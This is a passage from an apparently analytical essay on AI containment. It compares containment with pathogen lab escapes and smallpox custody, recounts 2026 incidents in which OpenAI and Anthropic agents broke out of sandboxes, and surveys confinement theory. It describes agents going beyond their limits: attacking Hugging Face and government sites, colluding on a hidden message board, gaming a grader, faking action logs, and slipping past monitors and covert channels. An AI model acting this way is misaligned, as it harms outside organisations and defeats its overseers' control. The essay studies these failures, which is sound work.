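Three of the escapes involved SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease whose epidemic had ended in July 2003. The virus escaped from a laboratory in Singapore that August, from one in Taiwan that December, and from the Chinese National Institute of Virology in Beijing in April 2004. The escapes in Singapore and Taiwan infected one person each, and the one in Beijing infected 11. About 900 people may have come into contact with the virus across the three incidents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six escapes instead of three because it treats the Beijing incident as four separate escapes. It also reports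 that the Taiwanese laboratory operated at biosafety level 4, the highest level.

None of these escapes started a new epidemic. But people with SARS fall ill, which helps doctors find them and trace their contacts, whereas a stolen copy of an AI model has no symptoms to help anyone find it.

The engineering failure was at Pirbright in southern England in 2007. Wastewater containing foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle and pigs, leaked from old, damaged drainage pipes and contaminated nearby farms. The leak bypassed the laboratory's main defences.

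By far the largest outbreak came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. Blacksell and colleagues link it to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and report that the factory had used expired disinfectants.

One of the American cases has no equivalent in prisons. In 2015, staff at Dugway Proving Ground, a military site in Utah, deliberately shipped anthrax that they thought was dead, but their process for killing the bacteria had been incomplete and the anthrax was still live. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by publishing the weights of a model that it wrongly believed to be safe. Containment would not prevent this, because the developer would be releasing the model on purpose.

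The true number of accidents is certainly higher than these reviews suggest. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) covered three more years and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. Three extra years can hardly explain the rise, so much of it probably comes from differences in what the two reviews searched for and counted. The paper also warns that most causes are unknown or under-reported, which is a reason for caution about the earlier review's neat breakdown of causes.

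Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, but Canada does. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 928 incidents there between 2016 and 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections in more than two decades. Most exposures don't cause infection, but the contrast still suggests that mandatory reporting reveals many failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

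Most of these failures do little harm. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of possible releases in the United States between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infection, but nobody died or infected anyone else. An AI developer might similarly have many small lapses and nothing serious for years.

The laboratory comparison also has a weakness, because viruses don't look for a way out. The pipes at Pirbright leaked because they were old, and the virus did nothing to find them. A capable AI that was trying to leave would search for similar weaknesses, so laboratory accidents may lead us to underestimate the risk. They may lead us to overestimate it for an AI that doesn't try to leave, since a virus can spread from person to person without help, but a file on the wrong computer does nothing until someone runs it.

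### Smallpox in two freezers

Smallpox is probably the closest thing to a precedent for holding something dangerous at a fixed level indefinitely. It killed at least 400 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022). In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that vaccination had eradicated the disease. The virus survived in laboratories, where frozen samples do not become more dangerous with age.

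Seventy-five laboratories held smallpox virus in 1975. The danger of having so many became clear in 1978, when Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, became the last person known to have died of the disease. She worked one floor above a laboratory that grew the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through a service duct, although other experts later disputed this.

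*Smallpox*, a history of the eradication campaign, reports that only six laboratories still held the virus by May 1980. According to *40 Years without Smallpox*, four held it in 1981 and two in 1984, one in Moscow and the other in Atlanta. In 1994 the Russian authorities moved the Moscow samples to Vector, a research centre in the Novosibirsk region of Siberia, because working with the live virus in Moscow was potentially dangerous.

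This arrangement was meant to be temporary. In 1986 a WHO committee saw no further need to keep the live virus. One of its members had consulted about 60 virologists, and only five wanted to keep it indefinitely. The committee later set a deadline of December 1993 for destroying it all. In 1994 it postponed the destruction, and in 1996 WHO's member states proposed June 1999 instead. That date passed too, and both laboratories still have the virus. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov now call its destruction pointless and want more research. They are not neutral, because they work at Vector, and that makes them a good example of how custodians find reasons to keep what they hold.

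Since 2007, WHO has had a mandate to inspect both sites every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight inspections in Atlanta and seven at Vector since 2009. Several were late, and Vector had none between February 2019 and October 2023. The visits usually take place after the laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance, so inspectors can enter areas that are normally hard to reach but don't see staff working with live virus. Even so, outside inspectors have kept visiting both countries through years of hostility between them. In Atlanta, WHO (2026) found sustained compliance with international standards and nothing that needed immediate correction.

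Blacksell and colleagues list no escape of smallpox virus from either site between 2000 and 2021, although the American agency that runs the Atlanta site had an accident with anthrax in 2014. The smallpox record is impressive and shows that people can contain something dangerous and unchanging for decades if they try hard enough.

It does not show that they knew where all of it was. On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, before his laboratory moved. At the back he found 12 cardboard boxes that were not his. They contained 327 glass vials, six with labels indicating smallpox. Later checks confirmed that the virus was present, according to Bernard in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, and Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov write that it was still alive.

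The labels suggested that the vials dated from about 1946 to 1964. The building dated from 1968, so they must have come from somewhere else, but FDA (2016) could not establish who had made them or how they got there. The agency had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, when smallpox was declared eradicated, or in 2003, when new federal rules on dangerous pathogens came into force. Several laboratories shared the room, and nobody was responsible for everything in it. After the discovery, about five hours passed before anyone told the official in charge of dangerous pathogens. A senior scientist then carried the vials to another building in a cardboard box.

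For thirty years, governments had wrongly believed that the smallpox virus existed in only two places. Nobody had locked up these vials because nobody knew they were in the room. No one caught smallpox from them.

AI developers would find it much harder to keep a complete inventory. They can copy a model in minutes, and may leave versions of it on backup drives, on rented computers and with business partners. Over several decades, some developers would close or merge, leaving some copies without an owner, as happened with the vials. Smallpox was also relatively easy to give up, because the virus was no longer much use to the dozens of laboratories that gave it up, and nobody was making large profits by selling access to it.

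Countries stopped vaccinating people against smallpox after eradication, so far fewer people are now immune, and the virus could do much more harm than in 1980. CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak* describes expert concern that the United States could not provide enough tests, vaccines and treatments if the virus got out. Advances in biology have also made it possible to create the virus from scratch, which is one reason Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov see no point in destroying the official samples. Guarding the two freezers that hold those samples doesn't stop someone from making the virus elsewhere.

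An AI model of fixed capability could become more or less dangerous over time. More people would have computers that could run a stolen copy. But if developers kept repairing the software weaknesses that the model could exploit, it might be less dangerous after thirty years than on the day they froze it. They would have to continue these repairs through long periods when nothing went wrong, whereas people stopped vaccinating against smallpox once the disease had disappeared.

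## What happened when AI companies confined capable models?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got past their restrictions, so prisons and laboratories are no longer the best evidence about AI containment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Only some were escapes; in others, an agent faked its results or did something its users had not wanted. The best-documented escape happened at OpenAI, which published a long technical report about it and let outsiders investigate.

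### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to attack a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI intended to keep them apart from one another. But the sandboxes shared a server that OpenAI ran so the agents could fetch software packages, and that server could reach the internet. OpenAI had also given the agents weaker safeguards than its public models have, because it wanted to measure the most the agents could do.

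According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives a fuller chronology, starting on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training a task that was impossible without internet access. The agent tried to get online through the package server and failed, but it left a file there. On 12 May another agent left the first unintended message, a note on the server asking other agents for a file it was missing. By the next day other agents had found such notes and started writing their own.

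By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the improvised message board. The activity continued for another month. On 26 June agents took control of the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

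OpenAI acted only after the server failed late on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. Staff investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator-level control, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The managers responsible for the response did not realise there was a message board, or how much the communication between agents mattered.

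On 8 July agents found a new way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Over the next two days they broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

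Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the incident had affected its own data. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert that day finally led to a proper investigation. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

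OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs quickly but took longer to withdraw the model behind most of the attack, a research model it had never planned to release. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 29 July, they found and shut down another version they had missed. OpenAI overlooked this version for only a few days, compared with the decades for which the American government overlooked a box of smallpox, but it did so while searching its own computers during an emergency.

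### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to score well rather than to be free. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, so agents that could not solve a task seldom gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat instead.

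Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands in the test, were on the main message board. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

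Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read about ExploitGym online and wrongly assumed that an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack achieved nothing, because OpenAI's grader did not check how they had obtained the flag.

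The attack confirms that a system can break out just because it can't finish its task inside. Developers can make such escapes less likely by setting solvable tasks and rewarding a model for stopping when it gets stuck. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

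Some of the agents' behaviour was more worrying than cheating. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others recognised that attacking another company was outside their task and did it anyway. But some refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data.

METR also found that the agents together reached milestones no single agent could have reached, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. A test of a single isolated agent would have missed this, so a capability level has to specify the number of copies. In this case, the sandboxes had failed to limit how many copies worked together.

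METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the first notes in May or the later attack on OpenAI's network. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

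The transcripts were also not fully trustworthy. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully faked part of the record of their actions, always on a small scale. They were trying to deceive the grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. The company also says none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors read. Still, anyone investigating a future escape will have to establish that the confined system has not edited the evidence.

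### OpenAI's second escape

After the attack, OpenAI paused training for two weeks, and on 18 August it announced tighter sandboxes and closer monitoring. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had written in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people should expect more incidents of this type, and another occurred about a month after the improvements.

On 20 September an agent working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since the August changes. OpenAI published an account of the incident within five days and said it had exposed a gap in the company's network controls. It paused training of its most advanced models again and stopped running the most capable ones until it had made its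 systems more secure.

Sending questions to a chatbot is much less harmful than breaking into a company, and this time OpenAI responded within days. But the escape is in one way stronger evidence than the attack on Hugging Face. Before July, OpenAI could say that it had not expected agents to behave like this. By September, it knew what it was guarding against and had just rebuilt its defences.

OpenAI also kept discovering older incidents. Kahn reports that the company acknowledged dozens more in which agents took unauthorised actions online, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In June an agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

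### Anthropic's open connections

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed an escape of its own in April, but in that case researchers had put an early version of Claude Mythos in a sandbox and told it to get out. It succeeded, and the researcher in charge found out from an email the model sent, which arrived while the researcher was eating a sandwich in a park, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*. The model also posted details of what it had done on several obscure public websites, which went beyond its instructions.

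This test is good evidence that the model could escape, but not that it would have done so unprompted. The researcher learned of the escape from an email the model sent, which is not reassuring, because a model concealing its escape would not have sent one.

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. It found six (about one in 23,500) in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

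In these cases, Claude was given internet access by mistake and did not break out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that ran some of its tests had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. The software stayed there for about an hour before the library's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it.

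Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models mistaking the real internet for part of the exercise. It revised this explanation in September, after its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that Claude had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Anthropic had at first been encouraged that a different model stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real, but that model usually kept going when the researchers re-ran the case.

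By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is the best available evidence that serious incidents are rare at Anthropic, though it depends on automated searches, which can miss incidents, as the first one did.

In another set of tests, the British institute AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. AISI relied on the model to stay within the scope of its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

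In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access restriction, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local governments in the US. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that these incidents did minimal harm and were much less serious than the earlier ones. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

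### How long it took anyone to notice

| Case | What was meant to contain the model | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first internet access in May | A sandbox without internet access | A team saw it within days, but OpenAI did not act for about six weeks | The shared server failed, and staff then repaired it |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face in July | The same sandbox after repairs | Eight days from the break-in to the alert | Many of the runs ended, and OpenAI later shut down the model |
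| OpenAI, September | A sandbox with tighter controls | Five days at most | OpenAI paused training and stopped running its most capable models |
| Anthropic, open connections | A sandbox that testers believed was offline | About three months for the April cases and seven for the January case | The runs ended without anyone noticing the problem |

OpenAI did not detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face until eight days after they broke in, when the attack was mostly over. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and that activity on the message board fell sharply by the end of the next day. If the runs had lasted longer, the agents would have had another week to work before OpenAI detected them.

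The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that agents were colluding. OpenAI's later account is in some ways worse, because some staff saw the message board in late May and again in late June, and nobody stopped the tests either time. The guards at Clinton Correctional Facility had skipped their checks, whereas OpenAI's staff had the relevant information but did not understand how serious it was. More alarms would not have fixed this unless somebody had the authority and the will to stop a run. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can do so. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

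Faster detection seems possible. OpenAI had software that monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thought that OpenAI had relied on a judgement made at the start of the test and should have reassessed the risk each time an agent gained a new ability (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

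But monitors can make the same mistakes as the models they watch. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents and found that one type would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the attack as simulated and not actually harmful. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

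### Were the sandboxes ever properly sealed?

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, takes these incidents as evidence that containment fails at the present level of capability. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks they show much less, because nobody had sealed these sandboxes to the standard of a nuclear plant.

Khlaaf is right that the sandboxes were weak. OpenAI let agents that it wanted to isolate share a server with an outside connection, and gave many of them the same credentials for it. Anthropic's partner left internet access on by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the way the test environment was set up. Nuclear engineers assume that any one barrier may fail, so they build several that work independently. After the attack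 on Hugging Face, OpenAI recommended the same approach for AI systems, which suggests that it had not followed that approach closely enough before.

Anthropic also looked for breakouts in recent tests that used its own sandbox software, and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did use several mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. So at least one company's sandboxes seem to have contained models for a while, though the models were not necessarily trying hard to leave.

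However, carelessness doesn't explain everything. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the attack, and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. Developers can remove unnecessary connections and add more barriers, but they can't repair a flaw before someone finds it, and these models are now very good at finding flaws. The September escape is even harder to blame on ordinary neglect, because OpenAI had spent weeks improving its defences.

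Hobbhahn's claim is therefore true of the sandboxes that leading companies use, but Khlaaf's objection leaves open that they could build much better ones for the same models. Building them would be easier if capability stayed fixed. Nuclear plants are safe partly because engineers can study a design for years and regulators can inspect it before anyone switches it on. That is hard to do for AI while the models and the computer systems around them keep changing. OpenAI warns in its technical report that changes to computer systems often open security gaps by accident. None of this settles whether any standard would hold a much more capable system.

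Strict sealing would also make some tests less useful. OpenAI connected its sandboxes to the package server because agents needed software to do their work, and AISI allowed internet access because it made the tests more realistic. Both organisations knew this carried some risk but underestimated it.

### Do newer models try to leave less often?

The best evidence that escapes are not simply getting worse comes from Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's researchers built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

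Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, did better in a different test, in which researchers placed it in a deliberately weakened sandbox. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model is also better at finding software flaws, so a more capable system is not always harder to contain in practice. Training can reduce a system's tendency to leave even as its ability to leave grows.

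Because researchers leave a way out on purpose, a test like this measures only a model's tendency to escape, not whether a properly built sandbox would hold a model that was determined to get out. A rate of 3.1% is also not small for a company that runs thousands of agents at once. In the attack on Hugging Face, the first few agents to find a way out told the others about it.

It is also hard to know how far the result applies outside the test. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one AISI test. The usual worry is that a model that suspects a test will behave better than it otherwise would, but Anthropic's incidents suggest that it could also behave worse. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions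 in the simulated exercise only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Mythos 5 had said the same while attacking real computers. A model that treats almost everything as a test might therefore be more careful in the real world than these figures suggest, or it might do real damage because it has concluded that its surroundings are simulated.

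## Could a container be built that no AI system can leave?

The sandboxes that failed in 2026 had avoidable weaknesses, so their failure doesn't settle whether a better container would hold. Computer scientists worked on a similar question long before capable AI existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The customer wants the program's results but doesn't want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson wanted a method that would confine any program, including one written to leak the data.

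Lampson found one rule that is certain to work, which he called total isolation. The confined program keeps no memory from one run to the next and never calls any other program. He thought this "quite impractical", because the operating system is also a program, and a confined program needs it even to read a file.

His examples of leaks show why the rule is so strict. A program could write the data to a file that its owner reads later, which is fairly easy to prevent. But it could also hide data in the bill its owner receives, or slightly vary the computer's speed in a pattern that another program can measure. This channel may be very slow, but a suitable encoding can make it reliable as long as the program has any effect on the computer's speed.

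Lampson's more practical rule allows a confined program to call other programs if each is either trustworthy or also confined. Security then depends on the trusted programs being trustworthy, which the package server in OpenAI's sandboxes was not. Lampson believed that designers could build a trustworthy operating system by listing every channel and blocking each one, but he doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it could carry.

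The owner of Lampson's program is outside the container and knows what to look for. An AI may have nobody outside watching for tiny changes in its computer's speed, so many covert channels might be of little use to it at first. The AI's ordinary answers are a bigger problem, because people read them and act on them.

### Security against usefulness

A completely sealed AI is useless, so every practical container lets something through, and its designers must decide how much. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) sorted containment methods by how much they hinder the people developing the AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people at most cognitive tasks.) Their 2017 guidelines added more examples.

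| Containment | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small | Firewalls, virtual machines and ordinary sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable | Constant outside supervision, or stopping the AI from learning about its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe | Allowing only a few yes-or-no answers, or putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach |

Babcock and colleagues thought that light containment would probably not hold a superintelligence, and that competing developers would avoid heavy containment because anyone who used it would fall behind. By their definition, the sandboxes that failed in 2026 were mostly light containment.

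An AI can still be useful under heavy containment. With only twenty yes-or-no answers, it could identify which of about a million compounds a chemist should test. Those answers are far too few to persuade the chemist of anything, but the chemist still has to decide whether to make the compound, which might be dangerous. Limiting an AI's output this strictly therefore works best when people can check its answers.

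### The proof that containment is incomputable

A container could inspect each of an AI's actions and allow only the harmless ones, instead of restricting all of its output. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. They call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm to humans and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy has to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm humans, which they call the harming problem.

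The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly for all programs. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

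The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm, that always finishes and always correctly decides whether a program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm harms humans if T stops, and otherwise it does not.
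5. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops, for any T and I.
6. Turing showed that no program can do this, so Harm can't exist.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. A checker for the superintelligence would then have to work for every program, and no checker does. They conclude that containment is "incomputable".

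This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no filter can stop everything harmful and allow everything harmless, which is a mathematical version of the trade-off between security and usefulness. A control strategy that blocked every action would be easy to compute and would never let harm through, and it fails their definition of containment only because it blocks harmless actions too. They accept that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. They point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

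Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, distinguishes between missing a forbidden action and failing to recognize a safe program. A gatekeeper who watches a program will eventually see any forbidden action it takes, but no method can certify every safe program as safe. His example is a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. A cautious gatekeeper could refuse to run it and lose very little.

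Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that such cases are rare unless someone builds them on purpose. This is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary software, because an AI that wanted to get out might build them.

A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper only has to know what the program will do in, for example, the next hour. But Pérez-Acle proved that a check which is always right can't be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program for the full hour in a sandbox. The gatekeeper would then already need a good sandbox to decide whether to let the program out. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much either, because a computer with just 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

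### Can anyone verify one frozen system?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the month after their paper appeared. The response traces the core of their argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. But engineers care about particular programs, and the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about those. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs, because engineers could design one that doesn't.

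*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that Rice's theorem does not always apply to traits such as being contained. But Pérez-Acle derives a version of the impossibility result directly from the halting problem, so the result does not seem to depend on Rice's theorem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can check arbitrary AI models and concludes that developers should build guarantees into a system's design, including that it always stops.

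CSER's distinction is encouraging for anyone who wants to fix capability at one level. A frozen model is one particular program, and no theorem rules out proving that it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. If a system can rewrite itself, no general method can determine whether a safety property that holds today will survive the next change. He considers this bad news, because he thinks a system that has stopped evolving is no longer general. A government that had deliberately frozen AI might be content with a system that is not general.

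Proving that a frozen model is safe would still be extremely hard. Nobody has defined harm to humans precisely enough for a mathematical proof, and even tiny programs can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one with five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. A coding agent with frozen weights also writes and runs new programs, which CSER suggested designers could avoid.

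Verifying the container would be more realistic. It can be a much smaller program than the model inside it, and its requirements are easier to define. One requirement might be that no data may leave except through a single channel. A proof that the container meets this requirement would hold whatever the model did, even if it ran its own programs. CSER mentions a correctly implemented operating system as one success of formal verification, the field that produces such proofs.

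But the proof would apply to a mathematical description of the computer, and real hardware does not always match its description. Babcock and colleagues cite an attack called RowHammer, in which a program corrupts a computer's memory by causing a physical glitch. The attack might work even if every line of the container's code were correct.

### Limits that even a superintelligence would face

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who work with the American think tank RAND, look for safeguards that don't depend on the defender being cleverer than the attacker. They hypothesise that the limits of computation, information theory and physics could support reliable defences against a superintelligence. They aim to slow the attacker down, make attacks require more resources and improve the chances of noticing them, but they don't expect perfect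 containment.

In their example, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. Alice and Bob add defences as they assume AIvan is more capable. They move their encryption keys offline, block radio signals with Faraday shielding, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they allow for AIvan inventing new physics and rely on a one-time pad.

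A one-time pad is a string of random bits as long as the message. Alice flips the bits of the message wherever the pad has a 1, and Bob uses the same pad to flip them back. For every possible message of that length, exactly one pad would have produced the text that AIvan intercepted, and all pads are equally likely. The text therefore reveals nothing about the message except its length, however intelligent AIvan is. Most other encryption relies on problems that people believe are hard, and a superintelligence might find an easier way to solve them.

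The pad protects the message only if Alice and Bob share it beforehand, keep it secret and never use it twice. AIvan would do better to look for the pad, or for someone who has it, much as OpenAI's agents found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face.

The example also concerns keeping an AI out of something, whereas a container has to keep one in. Restricting how fast data can leave would be more directly useful. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and its only outgoing channel carries 1,000 bits per second, sending them would take about 250 years. Greater intelligence wouldn't make the channel any faster. But 1,000 bits per second is also about 125 letters per second, far more than anyone can read, so a limit that protects the weights wouldn't stop the AI from persuading people. The AI might also send a small program instead of its weights.

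*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that mere humans have already beaten many of these safeguards. The malware Stuxnet reached air-gapped computers, which are disconnected from outside networks. People can be manipulated into opening a Faraday cage or handing over a password. Babcock and colleagues add that developers may connect an isolated computer themselves to get around a technical problem.

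The objection applies to these safeguards as people use them, but not to the limits they rely on. Tricking Alice into revealing the pad shows that RAND's approach depends on people following procedures for as long as the AI exists, not that anyone can decipher the message without the pad.

*Hardening against AI takeover* also doubts that there would be enough time. RAND's researchers want defenders to reassess their security repeatedly, which could take years, and AI may improve faster than that. This objection would mostly disappear if capability stayed fixed.

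### Could an AI talk its way out?

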